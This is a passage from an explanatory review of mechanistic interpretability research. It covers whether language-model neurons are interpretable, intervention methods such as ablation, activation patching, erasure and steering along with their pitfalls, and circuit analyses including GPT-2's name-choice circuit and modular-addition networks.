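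None of this rules out superposition in other networks. Experiments on size are more informative, because if a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated things, smaller networks should have more mixed neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small versions stood for broader categories instead. One neuron might cover all cars, where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds. But *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that allows only a few MLP neurons to be active at once, which makes them highly specific, and traces how compression makes them polysemantic. This suggests that a shortage of neurons can cause mixing in at least some language models.

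For the language models now in use, Cammarata's main evidence is an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model. Neurons in such models are slightly more complicated than the ones described so far. A typical neuron computes

a = g(w_gate · r) × (w_in · r)

and adds a × w_out to the residual stream, where r is the vector it reads, w_gate, w_in and w_out are fixed weight vectors, and g is close to 0 for strongly negative inputs and passes large positive ones almost unchanged. The first factor acts as a gate and the second can have either sign, so a neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Cammarata calls these its two poles and judges them separately. On this count, about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

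Estimates from 2023 were far lower. *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron a score of 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard all changed between the 1.7% and 90% estimates, so the gap doesn't measure progress. Just counting the two poles separately removes one source of apparent mixing. As Cammarata acknowledges, the share also depends on how weak an activation one considers and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, which one rater might count as one thing and another as several.

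Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing, then also detects something related to it, then something related to that. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic. Its history makes the combination understandable, but to know what the neuron is doing on a given text, one still has to work out which of these it is detecting.

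### Tests of strength and description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports tests of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came when its activation was above the 97th percentile of its own range or below the 3rd. This helps the case for describing the model in terms of neurons, because weak activations are the hardest to describe and the model can mostly do without them.

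To decide what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all the effect. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for "Tornado". They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. First, a judge model used the description to distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text is rarely close to a neuron's subject. In the second, harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions. Within the neuron's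 strong range, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Third, the agents could write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which shows that the descriptions apply beyond the examples they were based on.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Most earlier work described a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead studied what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron can add only a multiple of one fixed vector, w_out, whatever the input. They translated these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, a method for reading internal states, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

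One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active when the text calls for the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it calls for the name of the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w_out, and interpreting w_out without checking the sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

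The three-neuron network contains a simple example of this. If x stood for a prompt about password cracking and y for one about the Gospels, h1 would respond to two unrelated subjects, and both would affect the output through h1 in the same way.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This result is narrower than Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron that fires for unrelated reasons can still pass their test. It supports the claim that a neuron has a stable role, but not that we can tell the subject of the text from it. An auditor who sees the "John" neuron fire learns what word the model is likely to produce, but not whether the user is asking about scripture or about breaking into an account.

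*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tests neurons on the kind of practical task where SAEs had disappointed. It reports that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than probes trained on labelled examples, and that they steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. These results are respectable because neurons require no training or labels of their own.

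### Critics and open disputes

The 2026 case has commercial backing. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire while Goodfire was publishing or preparing this work (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*), and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research (*The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*). Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted Shone and Dunlap, backs Goodfire. These interests are a reason to want replication, but not to dismiss the measurements. Some support came earlier from elsewhere. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with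 their subjects.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Size range (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
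| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's 7.8% figure also leaves out one expert that processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps under Goodfire's rule to about 18%. The 2.9% is also somewhat suspect because, as Bushnaq points out, a small rise in error can represent a large loss of capability.

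The two sides are partly measuring different things. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a clear function, the full explanation of a single token would still be far too long to read. Particular behaviours may have much shorter explanations. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where six neurons, plus four that are always on, largely preserve a model's prediction when the researchers remove everything else in the MLPs of the same six layers. For many other prompts, the researchers found no such small group. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure directly.

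Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that safety researchers most need to explain behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and proposes testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, attempts to evade a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A description should also tell us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would. Accuracy on random text does not show that a description meets either requirement.

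Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream may still have superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, each with its own output vector, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of those vectors can be at right angles to one another, and the rest must overlap with some of the others. If Cammarata is right, neurons would be good units for describing what the MLPs do, but researchers would still need directions or learned features to describe the vectors that carry information between layers and that attention heads read.

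## What interventions show about how a network uses information

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by intervening, which means changing an internal value and checking whether the output changes. They may intervene on a neuron, a direction or a whole layer.

### Ablation, steering, erasure and patching

Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input (resample ablation). Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to an activation to push the model towards some property. Erasure alters activations so that a linear probe can no longer predict a property from them, ideally without disturbing anything else.

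Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In an example from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Researchers record the activations on the clean prompt, then run the corrupted prompt with one part's activation replaced by its recorded value. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part carried something that matters to the answer. (Patching is also known as an interchange intervention, especially when it serves to compare a network with an algorithm.)

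The usual measure is a difference in logits, which are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Here it would be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Researchers then normalise it:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the score is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch reversed three quarters of the drop caused by the corruption.

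The table shows what ablation does to the three-neuron network.

| x | y | Normal output | h3 set to 0 | h2 set to 0 | h2 set to its average, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Removing h3 doesn't change any output, so the network doesn't use the copy of x in h3. Setting h2 to zero changes only the output for (1, 1), which becomes 2. Setting h2 to its average, 0.25, changes all four outputs, because h2 never has that value on a real input. h2 therefore seems to matter for one input or for all four, depending on the replacement value.

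### Erasing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether a model uses the properties that probes can detect. They studied BERT, a 2018 language model, just before it predicts a word. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions that the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

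BERT's normal accuracy in this setup was 94%, because the word it had to predict was visible in the input. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
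| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property harmed BERT's word predictions. In the clearest case, a probe could read phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after they were erased. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, erasing the boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by about one percentage point.

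Six properties are too few to rule out a general relationship between readability and damage, and the result also depends on how one measures readability. The probe for types of name has the highest accuracy, but it is only 7 points better than guessing the most common label. If we rank the properties by improvement over guessing, the ranking agrees fairly well with the ranking by damage. The results still support the narrower conclusion that a readable property may go unused, but only at the point where the researchers intervened. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Their method also leaves intact any information that only a non-linear probe could extract.

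The large drops at the top of the table are less reliable than they look. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, which would damage almost any computation. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, erasing grammatical relations did less damage than removing the same number of random directions. They then used two more precise methods, which remove about one direction per label. When these methods erased grammatical relations, BERT still predicted 79% of words correctly with one and 87% with the other, compared with about 94% when the same number of random directions were removed. So BERT does use grammatical relations here, but much less than it seemed to in the original experiment.

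### Whether a part matters and what it does

Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance (whether changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). The zebra finch experiments they cite show how much the two can differ.

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues used a drug injection to temporarily silence Nif, a small brain region in songbirds. The birds' songs lost their structure and resembled the babbling of young birds, while injections just above Nif had no effect. After the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in other birds, those birds sang normally as soon as they resumed singing, two days later.

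Nif sends signals to a second region, HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. Recordings showed that activity in HVC collapsed when Nif was destroyed and returned over the following hours. The song was back to normal by the second day. HVC can probably produce the song without Nif but had adjusted to a steady level of input from it. Silencing Nif ruined the song, but Nif's role was closer to keeping HVC active than to specifying what to sing.

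The birds had little chance to relearn their songs, and a parallel experiment on rats makes relearning an even less likely explanation. Rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, failed at the task when the researchers silenced their motor cortex. But they could still do it after permanent damage to the same area, with no practice between the damage and the test. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, told Scientific American (*Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*) that such techniques may show what a circuit can do without showing what it normally does.

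Permanent damage can also make a part seem less important than it is. *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. Someone who tested the areas only one at a time might conclude that neither was needed.

Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state the operation they think a part performs, then predict which quantities later in the computation should change under an intervention and which should not. This is a stricter test than checking whether the final behaviour changes, because rival accounts of a part's role often imply the same change in behaviour.

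### When later parts make up for a removed one

Changing an early part of a network changes what later parts receive, and they may respond within the same run. This differs from a bird's recovery over several days, because a trained network's weights are fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might have taught it to cope with losing them.

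Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much a head's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They call this its direct effect. If nothing else reacted, removing the head would lower the logit by exactly that amount. They therefore define

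self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference between the actual and expected changes, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, but on some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

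Possibly 30% of the compensation for a removed head comes from normalisation, a rescaling step that most analyses ignore. Before computing logits, a model divides the final residual vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it, a 2% enlargement gives 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later part of the model has done anything new. Another cause is a small set of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier parts write, and that cancel less once the head's output is gone.

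Layers also partly cancel each other's work when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. This correction can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern. It may help explain why steering often requires such large additions, since the next layer can remove part of what the researcher adds.

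Self-repair makes a small effect from ablation ambiguous. The part may be idle, like h3, or it may do work that another part can take over. Méloux and colleagues call the second case *overdetermination*, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour. Removing two parts together can distinguish the cases, as it did for the eye-movement areas, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has almost 500,000 pairs to test.

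### How the corruption and the score affect the result

Researchers can corrupt a prompt by replacing key words with similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum", or by adding random noise to the vectors that represent those words. Zhang and Nanda compared both methods on the well-known result that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Patching produced a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak largely disappeared when they replaced words. Across variants of the experiment, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

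They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism as well as removing the information. They looked for evidence in a simpler task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain heads attend to the right name, "Mary", and copy it. After word replacement, these heads still attended strongly to one of the names, but after noise they divided their attention between both. Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention fully restored the model's preference after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. These results favour word replacement, at least where a suitable substitute exists.

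The choice of score matters because some parts of a network make the right answer less likely. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda detected this with patching when they measured logit differences, but not when they measured probabilities. The correct name's probability in the corrupted run was already only 3% on average, so it could hardly fall further. Using the logit difference also cancels the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head would affect whether the model says a name, but not whether it chooses John or Mary.

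### States that the network never reaches

On real inputs, the pair (h1, h2) in the three-neuron network is always (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1). If we copy h2 from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the pair becomes (1, 1) and the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which the network never produces by itself. The intervention correctly shows that h2 lowers the output, but it puts the network in a state that no input can cause.

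Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that such states are common. They tested three widely used types of intervention, including replacing activations with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder, and all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some of this movement is harmless. Any value of h3 leaves the output of the three-neuron network unchanged, however unnatural the value is. But an unnatural state can also switch on something that is otherwise always off. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has four inputs and three neurons:

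u1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if u1 + u2 + u3 is positive, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural inputs. A common way to steer from B to A is to add the difference between the two class averages, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State (a, b, c, d) | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
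| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering succeeds on both B inputs. On the first, it works entirely through u3, which is inactive on every natural input. On the second, it works through u1, which also identifies one of the natural A inputs. A researcher who looked only at the output would count both results as evidence of how the network recognises class A, and would be wrong about the first.

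The extra activity may also change the model's behaviour only in situations the researcher hasn't tested. Grant and colleagues show that researchers can reduce the problem by penalising unnatural states when they search for an intervention. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. They acknowledge that a closer state can still activate a hidden pathway, and that they have no general test for which departures from natural states are harmful. Whether a departure matters depends partly on the claim. The pathway may not matter if the aim is only to control a model, but a steering experiment at many times the natural strength is weak evidence by itself for an explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour.

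### Patching a direction through a dormant pathway

Patching along a single direction leaves the rest of the activation alone, so it looks like an especially precise intervention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can succeed with a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output by way of three neurons:

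(g1, g2, g3) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·g1 + 2·g2 + 1·g3 = x

The signal travels through g3. The neuron g1 varies with x but has no effect on the output, while g2 could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between g1 and g2, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The two activations, (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), differ along this direction because of g1. Patching adds 2 to both g1 and g2, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch used the variation in g1 to make g2 nonzero, but the result makes it look as if the direction carried x.

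Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, yet patching the whole layer made the preference slightly stronger. When they removed the component of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, like g1 in the example, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, both before and after the same removal.

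In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several developers of the search method rejected the word "illusion". They showed that g3, the neuron that supposedly carries the signal, also fails the removal test: without the component that cannot affect the output, patching g3 from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also noted that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regarded as a failure to find any structure, illusory or not. Makelov and colleagues had argued that requiring a changed answer is too strict a standard for a single part, since three parts that each shifted the preference by half would together reverse it.

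The reply is right about the test, and right that the toy network gives no firm reason to call one direction real and the other illusory. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the neurons would swap the directions' roles. Producing an unnatural state doesn't distinguish them either, because patching g3 alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces. The reply is weaker against the GPT-2 result, because that result doesn't rest only on the removal test. If the MLP layer normally passed information about which name came first to later layers, replacing its whole activation should have weakened the preference. The layer could still contain two signals that exactly cancel, and patching one direction would then expose one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, since their results suggest that almost any MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network would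 have to contain such a pair.

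## From single parts to a mechanism

Interventions can show that several parts of a network matter to a behaviour. To explain the behaviour, researchers also have to say what each part does and how the parts work together. Philosophers of science call such an account a mechanistic explanation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) follows William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

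In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, which he called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part must change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does must change the part. In the three-neuron network, h3 fails the first half because changing it never affects the output. The second half excludes background conditions, such as a computer's power supply. Cutting the power stops the computer from adding, but the power supply works the same way whether or not the computer is adding.

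Interpretability researchers more often speak of circuits. They represent a network as a graph, with parts such as neurons or attention heads as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out one task. It is less than a mechanism because a subgraph shows which parts are connected but not what they do. A circuit may also not work on its own. Researchers usually test one by replacing everything outside it with average activations, which keeps the effect of any outside part that does the same thing on every prompt.

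### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, does the John and Mary task from the patching experiments. An example prompt is "Mary and John went out, and John threw a ball to". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, and the average difference was 3.56. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

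Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later parts of the network. They first found the heads that act directly on the answer, then the heads that act on those, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
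| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also gives the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the final "to", pick up this record and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
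| Negative name movers | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | Do the copying if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested many of these roles separately. To check that the name movers copy whichever name they attend to, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and the position to avoid, with position having the larger effect.

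Some of these roles are better supported than others. Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights to check how the duplicate-token heads detect a repetition or how the induction heads produce a position. They also left the MLPs out of the circuit. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

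Wang and colleagues defined three tests to judge the circuit as a whole. Let M be the full model and C the circuit, and let F be the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. To calculate F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

A circuit C is faithful if it performs about as well as the model M, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, where F measures the logit difference. The gap was 0.46, and the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

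Faithfulness does not guarantee that the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, each sufficient for a score of 1. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, but removing A leaves the circuit with 0 and the model with 1. A complete circuit should keep matching the model under such removals. For every set K of parts in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

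Minimality guards against padding. For each part v, there should be some set K whose removal makes v matter:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large

In the three-neuron network, the circuit {h1, h2} passes all three tests. Adding h3 would leave it faithful and complete but not minimal.

Completeness was the hardest test for the name circuit. When the researchers removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over, an example of self-repair. With eight backup heads included, the circuit matched the model when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups. But they also searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, and for some of these the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about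 1% of that difference.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was even more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1, but removing parts at random quickly showed that it was incomplete. The worse explanation can therefore have the higher faithfulness score, and a circuit published with only that score could easily be missing half of the mechanism.

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, it should make more mistakes when the right name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead had no such effect. They acknowledge that people could have thought of these examples without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the researchers'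 account of the circuit had not covered.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers achieved a more complete reconstruction with a smaller network that does modular addition. This kind of addition starts again at zero on reaching a fixed number, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out how it does so.

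The network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle:

10 → (0.5, −0.866)  3 → (0, 1)

It combines them with the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B = 0.5 · 0 − (−0.866) · 1 = 0.866

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = −0.866 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5

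These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the angle for 1. The network then gives each possible answer c a logit proportional to the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. This cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.866 for its neighbours, 0 and 2.

That is a narrow margin, and with 113 numbers on the circle it would be narrower still, because the neighbours would get 0.998. The network widens the margin by using several circles with different step sizes. Suppose our clock has a second circle on which each hour is 150°. The neighbours get −0.866 there, so their total over both circles is 0, while the right answer's total is 2. The best wrong answers are now two hours away, and they get 0.5 on each circle for a total of 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles.

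The evidence for this algorithm is unusually strong because the researchers could replace parts of the network with the formulas. Five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the logits, and using those terms in place of the real logits slightly improved the network's predictions. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons were close to simple trigonometric formulas in a single step size, and replacing them with the formulas raised the prediction error by only 3%. When the researchers removed from the MLP's output the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than guessing.

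The reconstruction also changed the explanation of grokking. The network's accuracy on new examples rose suddenly after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the five circles alone could do the task and found that the circular mechanism had been growing since about pass 1,400. Accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the mechanism. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case in MLPs. Heavy errors in the training labels had kept some networks at 0.4% accuracy, but idealised networks built from the angles in their weights reached 95.8%, which shows that the weights contained most of the right structure.

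### The Clock and the Pizza

A similar network may not use the same procedure. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the algorithm above the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza, in networks whose attention was fixed rather than learned. The Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3 the average is (0.25, 0.067), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The logit for answer c is

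Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle of one step. The extra factor makes the Pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

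Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the division. They examined hundreds of newly trained networks and the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both kinds, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same filled disc, the shape made up of all sums of two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a single, more abstract algorithm for all of these networks.

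Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the networks' outputs, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues on an early internal stage. A shared early stage is good evidence that the networks are more alike than they seemed, but the measured differences in the logits remain. Whether these differences amount to a different algorithm depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers.

Large language models also appear to add numbers by representing them on circles. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same decimal addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. This mechanism combines circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. A number that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7, so the first two circles are enough to determine the last digit. *A Polyphonic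 Conception of AI Understanding* warns that phrases like "the addition circuit" hide how many interacting mechanisms there are.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit through a long series of hand-designed experiments. Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their program works backwards from the output through the network's connections. At each connection, it replaces the signal with its value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a date range with a later year, the program kept 68 of 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

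Testing every connection separately is slow. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output:

estimated effect = (replacement value − original value) × slope

The estimate is exact only if the output changes in a straight line. When both inputs to the three-neuron network are 0, the total inside h2 is −1. Small changes to that total don't affect the output, so the slope is 0. The estimated effect of changing the total to 1, its value when both inputs are on, is therefore 0, but the real effect is −2.

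Such a program returns a circuit only as a set of connections, with no explanation of what they do. The result also depends on the choice of prompts, corruption, score and deletion threshold. Attention heads and whole MLPs are large units, and each may do many unrelated things.

### Replacing the MLPs with features

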